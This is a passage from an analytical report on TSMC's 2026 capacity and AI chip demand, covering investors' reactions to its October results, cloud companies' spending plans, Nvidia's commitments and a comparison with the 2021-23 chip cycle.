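Arizona will add to the supply of 3-nanometer wafers from late 2027 but can do little to ease the shortage before then. In July, TSMC promised another $100 billion for the state without giving a firm schedule, so customers can learn little from the promise about supply in 2027 or 2028.

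The Arizona factories also do less to relieve the packaging shortage than their number suggests, because TSMC does most of its CoWoS packaging in Taiwan. Until it has enough packaging capacity in the United States, many accelerator wafers from Arizona will have to wait for the same packaging lines as wafers made in Taiwan.

TSMC's American customers also want some production in the United States in case of tariffs or a conflict over Taiwan, and TSMC accepts lower margins to provide it.

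Wei said in October that TSMC had also begun looking at sites outside Arizona and had sent a team to Texas. It was talking to Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project, about using capacity there. Wei said that several kinds of cooperation were possible but that TSMC would have to run the factory. None of the new capacity TSMC had described could produce chips soon.

### Is TSMC building too slowly?

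Lu Hsing-chih, a veteran semiconductor analyst in Taiwan, doubted after the call that even much higher spending would be enough. Newtalk reported Lu's reasoning, which rests on assumptions rather than TSMC figures. Lu assumed that the $60 billion to $64 billion budget for 2026 would raise TSMC's total capacity by only about 10%, and that spending $90 billion to $100 billion in 2027 would raise it by about 15%.

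TSMC could increase its shipments faster than its capacity in 2027 by using its factories more fully. Lu assumed that TSMC used 90% of its capacity on average in 2026 and would approach 100% by the end of the year. With 10% more capacity, all of it in use, TSMC could ship about 22% more wafers in 2027, which fits Lu's estimate of 20% to 25%. With no spare capacity left, shipments in 2028 could grow only as fast as capacity, by about 15%. Lu doubted that this would satisfy Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Arm, which all want more of their own AI chips made.

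Lu also questioned Huang's statement that revenue would grow faster than capital spending. Lu estimated that this would require TSMC to earn about 20% more per wafer in 2027, through higher prices and more sales of 2-nanometer chips. Together with 20% to 25% more wafers, this would raise revenue by 44% to 50%. Even then, revenue might not grow faster than capital spending, which would rise 45% if it reached $90 billion and 61% if it reached $100 billion.

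The assumed 20% rise in revenue per wafer is somewhat plausible, since TSMC's revenue per wafer rose by about 17% in 2025 and the move to 2-nanometer production should push it up further. The assumption that TSMC would spend as much as $100 billion in 2027 is more doubtful, since that was well above the analysts' average forecast.

Total capacity is also a misleading measure of how many AI chips TSMC can make, because it includes large, older factories that are hardly growing. If a process accounts for 5% of a company's wafers, doubling it adds only 5% to total capacity. TSMC said that its total capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year and that most new capacity would be for advanced processes, according to 박. Its output of AI chips can therefore grow much faster than the 10% to 15% in Lu's calculation. Lu may still be right that it won't grow fast enough,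 since TSMC expected a tighter market in 2027.

### Or too quickly?

On the call, Laura Chen asked how TSMC would change its plans to reduce the opposite risk, that the industry would build too many factories. TSMC's customers might be unable to use all the chips they had planned for if data centers lacked electricity, their owners ran short of money, or suppliers could not deliver enough memory and other parts.

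TSMC answered that its estimate of demand already allowed for these problems. It had questioned the cloud companies and sent its own staff to check construction and power supply at data centers in the United States. Wei said the feedback was good.

TSMC can learn from site visits whether a data center that should open in 2027 will have power. The factories it is starting now should be in full production in 2029, and it has to rely on forecasts to judge whether the data center's owner will want to build another one by then.

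If TSMC misjudged demand, the cost would come mainly through depreciation. TSMC spreads the cost of most machines over five years, so if it spent $62 billion a year on them for five years, its annual depreciation would rise to about $62 billion. That is 35% of its expected revenue for 2026, slightly more than the share of third-quarter revenue that went to all production costs. The real amount would be lower because buildings last longer than machines, but spending at this level makes sense only if sales keep growing. $62 billion would be about 23% of the roughly $275 billion in revenue that TSMC forecast in January for 2029.

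In TSMC's last downturn, revenue fell by 16% in US dollars between the fourth quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2023. Gross margin fell from 62.2% to 56.3%, mostly because the factories were used less while their depreciation continued. A similar fall in sales after several years of record spending would probably hurt profits more.

TSMC also showed in that downturn that it can cut spending. In January 2022 it planned to spend $40 billion to $44 billion that year, but it spent about $36 billion, and then about $30 billion in 2023. Construction is hard to stop once it has begun, but TSMC can leave the buildings empty and put off buying the machines, which cost much more. It can also move equipment between processes, which gives it some protection as long as customers want at least one of them.

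TSMC is more likely to have too little capacity in 2027 and more at risk of having too much from 2028 onward. It can add little supply in 2027 beyond what it has already started, so a moderate fall in demand would mostly shorten customers' wait. From 2028, several new factories will be running, and TSMC will need enough orders to cover their costs.

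## How investors reacted in the days after the report

TSMC's strong forecast did not lift AI shares at first. TSMC's own shares slipped on October 16, the first day investors in Taipei could respond, and US chip shares fell sharply the same day. Chip shares recovered somewhat on October 19, but by then investors had other news to react to.

### Which price moves came after the results

Taiwan's main index, the Taiex, fell about 1,660 points, or 3.4%, on October 15, but TSMC's results didn't cause the drop. TSMC published them at about 1:30 p.m., when trading in Taipei ends, and Focus Taiwan had already reported a drop of more than 1,500 points that morning.

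Regular trading in Seoul continued for about an hour after TSMC's results, but the KOSPI closed only slightly above the level at which the exchange had halted trading.

American investors had eight hours to read the results before New York opened. TSMC's US-listed shares still fell more than 4% in early trading, according to the Liberty Times' *台積電法說變法會？ADR大暴跌 輝達、AMD臉綠* (2026), and closed down 1.7%, according to Kiplinger's *Stocks Churn Up Even as Tech Gets Chipped*. Some of that loss may have reflected the selling in Taipei that morning rather than investors' view of the results.

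### TSMC's shares in Taipei

Taipei offers a better test, because its last closing price before the reaction dates from almost the moment of the results.

| | TSMC share price | Taiex |
|---|---|---|
| October 15 | NT$2,440 | 46,970 |
| October 16 | NT$2,420 | 47,111 |
| October 19 | NT$2,420 | 46,822 |
| October 20 | NT$2,405 | 46,293 |
| Change over the three sessions | −1.4% | −1.4% |

On October 16, the first day after a report that beat expectations, TSMC's shares fell 0.8% while the Taiex rose 0.3%. TSMC's fall took 160 points off the index, according to 卡優新聞網's *今日台股》台積電法說會後軟腳！跌20元收2420元 台股終場上漲141點、站回4.7萬點* (2026). That implies TSMC makes up about two-fifths of the Taiex and that the rest of the market rose by about 1.1%, almost two percentage points better than TSMC.

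MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, still rose 2% that day on reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had ordered a custom AI chip from it.

Foreign brokers praised TSMC's results and raised their price targets, 林 (2026) reported in *焦點股》台積電：法說後外資喊買 平盤撐場*. At a book launch on October 16, Wei said that the share price really had fallen after the call and that he wasn't in a very good mood, according to 林.

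Analysts' higher price targets are compatible with a lower share price. The midpoint of TSMC's revenue forecast was 6% above analysts' average estimate, so they had good reason to expect higher profits. The share price fell about 1%, so if analysts raised their profit estimates by 5%, the shares would cost about 6% less relative to expected profits.

Investors may have already expected a forecast this good, since TSMC usually forecasts low and its shares had risen by almost two-thirds in 2026. Or they may have believed the fourth-quarter forecast but doubted that such profits would last. The share price is consistent with both explanations. At NT$2,420, a share cost about 21 times TSMC's annual profit per share at the third-quarter rate, which makes sense only if profits stay high for many years.

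Foreign investors sold more slowly after the results. Over October 15 and 16 they sold about 56 million more TSMC shares than they bought, according to 三立新聞網's *難怪魏哲家早知股價會跌！台積電連兩日遭砍5.6萬張 凶手是「它」*. About 34 million of those net sales came on October 15, before the results, and about 22 million the next day. The second day's net sales were worth roughly $1.6 billion but amounted to less than 0.1% of TSMC's shares.

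The best evidence that the report helped comes from October 19. US chip shares had dropped sharply the previous Friday, and the Taiex fell by more than 900 points during the day but closed only 289 points lower, with TSMC unchanged, according to *台股跌289點收46822點守住季線 台積電平盤作收* (吳, 2026). Analysts cited in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares end lower but fall limited as tech stocks rally late* (2026) attributed the recovery to investors who bought TSMC and other large technology companies late in the session. TSMC's forecast may have encouraged these buyers, though they may simply have thought prices had fallen far enough.

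The next day, TSMC fell by NT$15 and the Taiex by 1.1%, although US technology shares had rebounded overnight (吳, 2026, *美股反彈救不了！台股終場跌529點失守4萬6300點 台積電跌15元*). Over the three sessions, TSMC and the index lost the same percentage. If the report had any lasting effect on TSMC's shares, it was too small to distinguish from ordinary daily movements.

### Chipmakers and CoreWeave

CNA's *US stocks end higher as AI shares stabilise* (2026) reported that pressure on AI shares had eased somewhat on October 15, while Deutscher's *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff* (2026) described the selloff as continuing. Both descriptions were fair, since Nvidia fell 1.8% that day, less than the 3.2% it had lost the day before.

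On October 16 the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large US-listed chip companies, fell 3.8% and the memory maker Micron fell 5.6%, according to 三立新聞網's *台股收盤／台積電平盤撐場！台股收斂跌勢跌289點 玻纖布相對抗跌*. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 0.4% as Nasdaq Climbs After AI Selloff* (2026) noted that this was the index's eighth fall in a row, its longest losing streak since October 2008.

| | October 15 | October 16 | October 19 |
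|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | +0.1% | about −2% | +1.1% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −0.8% | −3.8% | rose |
| CoreWeave | +5.9% | −6.8% in early trading | −0.4% |

The Nasdaq's change on October 16 is an estimate based on its closing levels on other days. CoreWeave's figure for that day comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave Leads a Broad Sell-Off in Compute and Data-Center Stocks* (2026) and is from 20 minutes after the market opened. IREN and Applied Digital, which also run AI data centers, were down more than 5%.

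On October 15, Nvidia fell and CoreWeave rose. On October 16, chipmakers and companies that rent out AI computing power fell together. On October 19, chipmakers rose and CoreWeave fell. That was the only day when shares moved as expected if TSMC's report had eased the worry about chip demand but not the worry about how companies such as CoreWeave would pay for their chips.

TSMC's results are also unlikely to have caused CoreWeave's gain on October 15. Eight hours after the results came out, the shares opened at about $61.80, 6% below their previous close. They climbed to almost $70 by the end of the day.

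Deutscher offers a more likely cause, writing that chip shares recovered some of their losses after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg that CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling. This fits the timing better and would explain why CoreWeave rose so much more than the chipmakers. But Huang was not a neutral judge, since Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave and sells it chips.

CoreWeave lost 25.2% over the week, but much of that was unrelated to investors' response to TSMC. The stock fell 15.5% on October 14, a drop Deutscher attributed to a post on X about the company's debt. Its combined loss over October 14 and 15 was about 11%. The rest of the week's decline came on October 12, 13 and 16, and only October 16 was after the report.

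CoreWeave's bonds reflect the worry about financing more directly than its shares do. One bond, due in 2031, yielded more than 16% at some point that week and 15.1% on October 19, according to EconoTimes. Lenders had become slightly less worried, but the yield was still very high.

CoreWeave had $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June and paid $558 million of interest that quarter, or about 6% a year. Replacing $10 billion of that debt at 15% would raise its annual interest bill by about $900 million. That is closer to a worst case, because loans secured by its chips and customer contracts should cost less than 15%. But nothing in TSMC's results would make the loans cheaper.

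### Could a chip shortage help CoreWeave?

Some analysts thought investors had become too pessimistic about CoreWeave. Brad Zelnick of Deutsche Bank kept a Buy rating on the shares and a 12-month price target of $150, more than twice their price, Kiplinger reported. He pointed to the company's customers and its record of turning backlogged orders into revenue, but accepted that its future depended on the success of AI.

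Goldman Sachs raised its rating on CoreWeave from neutral to buy. The bank expected CoreWeave to have an advantage over rivals while computing capacity was scarce, and to earn more from each megawatt over the next two years. CoreWeave's shares rose more than 7% on October 19 but lost the whole gain before the close.

Goldman's argument makes TSMC's report somewhat relevant to the financing worry. If TSMC can't make enough chips in 2027, companies that already have working data centers can charge more for computing capacity, which makes it easier for CoreWeave to pay its lenders. From 2028, when several new TSMC factories should be running, that capacity might become cheaper while CoreWeave still has debts to repay or refinance.

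Goldman could be right about the shortage and the lenders could still be right to demand 15%, because a shortage would not remove the refinancing risk that bond investors had described to MarketWatch.

In South Korea, investors also seemed more concerned about CoreWeave than reassured by TSMC. The Korea Daily's *KOSPI crash* (2026), published three days after the results, described CoreWeave's falling bonds as the final shock to an already fragile market. It added that holding limits kept Korean institutions from buying more as foreign investors sold. Some of the experts it cited attributed the fall to capital markets rather than the chip industry. TSMC's results support their view that the chip industry was not the problem, but Korean institutions still could not buy more.

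### Other reasons for the rebound

The broader US market rose on October 15, but chipmakers fell, so TSMC's report probably did not drive the gains. The S&P 500 rose 0.3%, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which contains fewer technology companies, rose 1.1%. Nike led the Dow with a gain of 5.3%. The Nasdaq rose less than 0.1%.

Lower bond yields are a better explanation. The 10-year Treasury yield fell from 5.19% to 5.09%, even though US producer prices had risen 1.3% in September, more than twice what economists expected. Louis Navellier, an investment manager, told Kiplinger that investors thought this might be the worst of the inflation news. He also rejected the view that share prices left no room for disappointment, and expected profits at S&P 500 companies to grow by at least 33%.

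Strong earnings at other companies also lifted the market that day despite concerns about AI spending and inflation, according to Choe (2026) in *Wall Street muscles higher despite more swings for AI stocks*. On October 20 a fall in oil prices supported the S&P 500 and the Dow, while the Nasdaq ended almost unchanged at 26,425, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Ends Almost Unchanged After a Volatile Session for AI Stocks* (2026). That was still 1% below its last close before TSMC's results. ABC News' *US stocks nudge higher as SpaceX, Tesla and Nvidia climb* (2026) reported that Nvidia was rising again early on October 21, in a market lifted by profits at SpaceX and the bank Capital One.

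ASML's October 14 results are a less convincing explanation for the rebound, because its own shares fell that day. Slightly disappointing revenue may have contributed to the fall. But two of the most important companies in the chip supply chain had reported more demand than they could meet, and the shares of both had fallen. Investors who sold AI shares that week were probably not worried mainly about chip orders for the next few months.

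TSMC's report may still have had an effect. AI shares might have fallen much further if TSMC had cut its forecast, or even left it unchanged, but nobody can observe what would have happened. It is hard to argue that the report ended the selloff, because US chip shares had one of their worst days of the month the day after it came out.

AP's *Broadcom and other AI stocks lift Wall Street closer to another record* (2026), published on October 27, attributed weeks of swings in AI shares to worries that borrowing to pay for data centers and chips had become expensive.

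## Late October to early December: later sales and customers' spending plans

TSMC's October sales kept it on course to meet its fourth-quarter forecast, at least at the exchange rate it had assumed. The large cloud companies left their 2026 spending plans almost unchanged, and Nvidia's spending commitments to its suppliers were much larger than in the summer. Less reassuringly, the spending was using up cash quickly.

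### October sales

On November 10, TSMC reported October revenue of NT$586.89 billion, 14.7% more than in September and 14% above the previous monthly record, set in August, according to 黃 (2026), in *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成*. This was 59.7% more than the NT$367.47 billion TSMC (2025) reported for October 2025.

To meet its fourth-quarter forecast, TSMC needs average monthly sales of NT$554 billion to NT$576 billion, at NT$31.8 to the US dollar. October's sales were above that range, so November and December could be somewhat weaker without TSMC missing the forecast.

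| Point in the forecast range | Average needed in November and December (NT$ billion) | Compared with October | Compared with the same months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 538 | −8% | +59% |
| Midpoint | 554 | −6% | +63% |
| Top | 570 | −3% | +68% |

October was the strongest month of the fourth quarter in both 2024 and 2025, so sales in November and December 2026 will probably be lower than October's. In 2025, November's sales were 6.5% lower than October's, according to insideHPC's *TSMC November Revenue up 25% YoY* (2025), and December's were lower still. The same pattern in 2026 would bring the quarter's revenue to about $52.5 billion, just above the bottom of TSMC's forecast range. At NT$33 to the dollar, close to the rate EconoTimes used in November, it would be only $50.6 billion.

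October's record therefore supports the forecast but doesn't confirm it. TSMC is due to report November's sales around December 10. If they come to NT$554 billion, they will be lower than October's but 61% higher than a year earlier, and consistent with the midpoint of the forecast at an exchange rate of NT$31.8 to the US dollar.

黃 attributed October's sales to new iPhones and AI chips. TSMC's shares closed at NT$2,285 that day, 6% below their price on October 15.

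### What the large cloud companies planned to spend

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta had combined capital expenditure of more than $210 billion in the third quarter, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which also tracks their plans for 2026. That was 22% more than in the second quarter and 84% more than a year earlier.

| US$ billion | Plan in January | Plan in July | Plan in October | Spent in the third quarter |
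|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 | 45.2 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 | 210 |

Microsoft was the only one to lower its plan. According to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, chief financial officer Amy Hood mentioned delays in capacity that other companies were supposed to deliver and said demand still exceeded supply. The cut is therefore poor evidence of weaker demand, but it does show that a buyer's plans can slip even when it has plenty of money and customers.

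None of the four gave an amount for 2027, but Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thought a combined $1 trillion was likely, about 37% more than in 2026.

These plans fit TSMC's description of strong demand, which was based partly on what the same companies had told it. The plans also cover much more than chips. Alphabet said about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and the rest to data centers. The money for servers pays for memory and Nvidia's profit as well as TSMC's work. If memory prices rise, a cloud company can spend more without getting more processors.

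The plans for 2026 also imply that spending will level off in the fourth quarter. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves roughly $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, about as much as they spent in the third. The remainder may be larger, because Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon appears to include leases that Amazon's own cash target leaves out.

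### Why investors sold on October 29 and 30

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on October 29, wiping out more than $500 billion in market value. Its operations brought in $42.3 billion of cash in the third quarter, but it spent $51.4 billion on capital expenditure, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). This left a free cash flow deficit of $9.1 billion. The deficit had been $5.9 billion the quarter before, according to The Irish Times' *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss* (2026). Some of the third-quarter deficit came from unusual spending on a European Commission fine and on inventory for systems based on Alphabet's own AI chips, which it was starting to sell.

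MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026) reported that investors also feared AI was hurting Alphabet's search business, where revenue growth had slowed to 12%, from 17% in the second quarter. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion, which beat analysts' estimates, though some large investors had hoped for growth of more than 115%. Alphabet's earnings per share were far below estimates, mainly because of an $8.6 billion paper loss on its investments.

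A cloud business that doubles in a year needs more AI chips, and a slowdown in search advertising doesn't directly reduce the need for them. But search advertising funds much of Alphabet's AI spending, so a long slowdown would eventually make the chips harder for the company to afford.

The selling on October 29 was fairly narrow. The Nasdaq lost 1.4%, but the S&P 500 lost only 0.3% and eight of its 11 sectors rose, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026).

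Amazon reported results after the market closed that day. Its revenue and earnings missed estimates, and it forecast lower operating profit for the holiday quarter than analysts had expected. Chittum reported that Amazon's free cash flow had fallen from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion over the past year. The shares dropped about 7% in late trading. The next morning, AP's *The sell-off for tech stocks worsens and drowns out strength elsewhere* (2026) named Amazon and Intel as leaders of the market's decline.

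By the end of October 30, however, Amazon's shares had fallen only 1.4%, while Intel's had fallen 28.6% after a weak revenue forecast, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tumble amid Big Tech earnings misses, AI spending fears* (2026). The Nasdaq fell 2.9%. Amazon's outlook probably explains investors' mood that morning better than it explains the size of the day's losses. Rising oil prices and hints of higher interest rates from Federal Reserve officials also hurt stocks.

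SK Hynix had already fallen 7.1% and Samsung 3.0% in Seoul, where trading closed before New York opened. Kang Jin-hyuk, an analyst at Shinhan Securities, blamed a series of disappointing results from technology companies and chipmakers (Jun, 2026, *KOSPI falls 3.48% as US tech earnings fuel AI investment concerns*).

Investors were objecting in part to the spending that kept TSMC's factories full, and their objections matter for TSMC if executives give in. In October 2022, Meta said it planned capital expenditure of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023. Its shares fell by about a quarter the next day, and it cut the plan several times over the following months, eventually spending about $28 billion. In October 2026, by contrast, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan."

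### Nvidia's results and its promises to suppliers

On November 17, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending October 25, up 20% from the previous quarter and 103% from a year earlier. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion of that. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 3%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

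Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter is 12% more than it sold in the October quarter, but most of that growth comes from an extra week. Nvidia sold about $8.9 billion a week in the 13 weeks to October 25, and the forecast works out to $9.3 billion a week over 14 weeks, only 4% more. Like TSMC, Nvidia tends to beat its forecasts. Its sales in the October quarter were 7% above the $108 billion it had forecast. If it beat the new forecast by the same percentage, weekly sales would rise by about 12%, still well below the previous quarter's 20% growth.

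Nvidia raised its outlook for revenue growth in fiscal 2028, which covers most of calendar 2027, to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

Nvidia's commitments to suppliers also rose, from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter over the summer and then to $390 billion in the autumn. The chips and systems it sold in the October quarter cost about $29 billion to produce, so $390 billion would cover more than three years at that rate. If sales grow as fast as Nvidia expects, it will use up the supplies much sooner.

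Nvidia's purchase commitments are better evidence of TSMC's future sales than a forecast, because Nvidia would lose money by breaking them. But much of the committed money will go to other companies. Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* attributed the summer increase in commitments mainly to purchases of memory, which TSMC doesn't make.

Nvidia's mix of customers also became slightly less worrying. In August, about half of its data center business came from customers other than the largest cloud companies (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). That share fell to 44%, or $47.5 billion, in the October quarter. Most of the growth since the summer must have come from the largest cloud companies, which can borrow more cheaply than CoreWeave. Over the whole year, though, sales to the other customers nearly tripled, while sales to the largest cloud companies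 rose by roughly 70%.

### Where the buyers' money comes from

The cloud companies, which Wei had called "very rich" in January, were still rich but had much less cash to spare. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion over the 12 months to the end of September, down from $151 billion over the 12 months to the end of June and $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter alone, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

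If the four spend $1 trillion in 2027, their spending will rise by about $270 billion from 2026, an increase of over four times their free cash flow of the past year. They would have to bring in much more cash from their operations, borrow, or draw on savings. Companies of this size can borrow or use savings for some time, but TSMC's customers would then depend more on lenders, whose willingness to keep lending is harder to check than how much cash the companies hold.

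AI developers are one step further down the supply chain from TSMC. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic will pay over many years, and its revenue had grown about twelvefold in the past year, but it can meet the commitments only if it keeps growing quickly or raises a lot more money.

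Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised about $81 billion, according to AP's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is 9% of the commitments.

Alphabet also had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, not counting another $152 billion for leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Adding this to Anthropic's $895 billion and Nvidia's $390 billion could count the same expected purchase of computing more than once, because Anthropic rents computing from cloud companies, including Google, which order chips and servers to provide it. If Anthropic reduced its plans, several of these figures could fall.

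Nvidia has been helping some of its buyers pay. According to Tunguz (2026), customers owed it 60 days' worth of sales in the summer, up from 45 days a quarter earlier, and it held $101 billion of shares in AI startups and companies that rent out computing. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* noted that Nvidia has also promised credit support for AI data centers, including up to $105 billion for an OpenAI campus in Ohio. By November, its commitments to suppliers and customers together had reached $540 billion, according to Shilov's (2026) *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

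TSMC's accounts are less reassuring than they look, because Nvidia can pay TSMC promptly while waiting much longer for its own customers to pay. If a company like CoreWeave, which had $35.6 billion of debt in June, had trouble paying, Nvidia would be affected before TSMC.

### Do full factories mean lasting demand?

TSMC's factories were full, and they seem likely to stay full beyond the current quarter. Nvidia has signed contracts for years of supplies. Customers have also sometimes paid TSMC in advance to reserve capacity, which makes them less likely to cancel. Most importantly, other customers are waiting to replace any that drop out.

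Orders may overstate demand, however, because customers who expect a shortage may request more than they need. A company that needs 100,000 accelerators but expects to receive only 70% of its order would request about 143,000. Once the supplier could fill every order, the company would request 100,000, and its orders would fall by 30% even though its needs had not changed.

A customer can't easily place the same order for advanced chips at two foundries, but companies that buy or rent the chips can still duplicate demand. A cloud company unsure of getting enough Nvidia processors can order more of its own custom chips. An AI developer can reserve capacity from two cloud companies to be sure of getting it from one. TSMC makes all of these chips, so it could receive two sets of orders for the same future work, though it says it takes inflated forecasts into account.

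Another difficulty is that a few companies make most of the spending decisions. The largest cloud companies bought 56% of what Nvidia sold for data centers in the October quarter. They watch one another closely and answer to the same investors, so they may well change course together, whereas with thousands of buyers some of the mistakes would cancel out.

Continued use of AI would not guarantee continued growth in chip orders either, because orders depend on how much computing capacity companies add each year. If a cloud company has 1 million accelerators and wants 2 million a year later, it has to buy 1 million. If it wants 2.8 million the year after that, it has to buy only 800,000, so its orders fall by 20% even though its capacity grows by 40%. Replacing old equipment adds some demand, though Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years.

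More efficient software could have a similar effect. Meta said its AI agent, Muse, needed a lot of computing, but it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If most of that gain comes from needing less computation, people would have to use Muse about ten times as much for it to need the same number of chips. They might, since people tend to use AI more when it gets cheaper, but no one can tell from TSMC's order book whether they will.

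Finally, many months pass between ordering a chip and using it, and problems can arise in that time, as with Microsoft's late capacity. A buyer with chips it can't yet install has a good reason to order fewer next time, and TSMC would see the change months after the problem began.

### The chip shortage of 2021 and the decline that followed

TSMC went through a similar shortage during the pandemic, when people bought more computers and other electronics, carmakers ran out of chips, and manufacturers tried to secure whatever chips they could. TSMC's revenue grew by 25% in US dollars in 2021 and by 34% in 2022, then fell by 9% in 2023.

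Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2021 that uncertainty had led to double booking and that somebody in the supply chain must be stockpiling chips. TSMC knew that some orders were inflated but kept expanding because it couldn't tell exactly which ones.

In July 2022, TSMC told investors that customers had begun to reduce their inventories. It also said that demand still exceeded what it could supply and that capacity would stay tight for the rest of the year.

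| Quarter | TSMC's revenue (US$ billion) | Change from the previous quarter | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 | 17.57 | +12% | +36% |
| Q2 2022 | 18.16 | +3% | +37% |
| Q3 2022 | 20.23 | +11% | +36% |
| Q4 2022 | 19.93 | −1% | +27% |
| Q1 2023 | 16.72 | −16% | −5% |
| Q2 2023 | 15.68 | −6% | −14% |
| Q3 2023 | 17.28 | +10% | −15% |
| Q4 2023 | 19.62 | +14% | −2% |

The July statement was broadly right about 2022, when revenue set another record in the third quarter and barely fell in the fourth. But the shortage, though real, protected TSMC for only about half a year, and by the second quarter of 2023 revenue was 22% below its peak.

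Firm orders didn't prevent the decline. In 2021, Nvidia paid suppliers more than $1 billion in advance to secure capacity. When sales of graphics cards slumped in 2022, it took a charge of more than $1 billion for inventory it no longer expected to sell. The contracts protected its suppliers for a while by moving the loss to Nvidia, but they didn't require Nvidia to order as much the next time.

TSMC's shares lost more than 40% of their value between January and October 2022, while its quarterly revenue was still setting records. Rising interest rates were part of the reason, so the fall didn't only reflect expectations about chip demand. But TSMC's sales declined in 2023, so its record revenue in 2022 wasn't a good reason to dismiss the fall in its shares.

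The comparison is limited because the 2022–23 decline came mainly from PCs and smartphones, which millions of people had bought early and didn't need to replace. In October 2026 the largest buyers were still short of computing capacity and expected to spend more in 2027, unlike PC and phone makers in late 2022. Accelerators are also expensive and quickly outdated, so companies have less reason to stockpile them.

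In other ways TSMC is more exposed now. High-performance computing brought in 41% of its revenue in 2022 and 68% in the third quarter of 2026, so a fall in AI orders would be harder to make up elsewhere. The AI boom helped end the last slump in 2023, and TSMC's quarterly revenue passed its old peak in the second quarter of 2024. TSMC would need another source of growth to recover from a fall in AI orders.

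Year-over-year growth would be slow to show a downturn. If TSMC meets the midpoint of its fourth-quarter forecast and revenue then falls by 16%, as it did in early 2023, revenue in the first quarter of 2027 would be about $44.8 billion, still 25% more than a year earlier.
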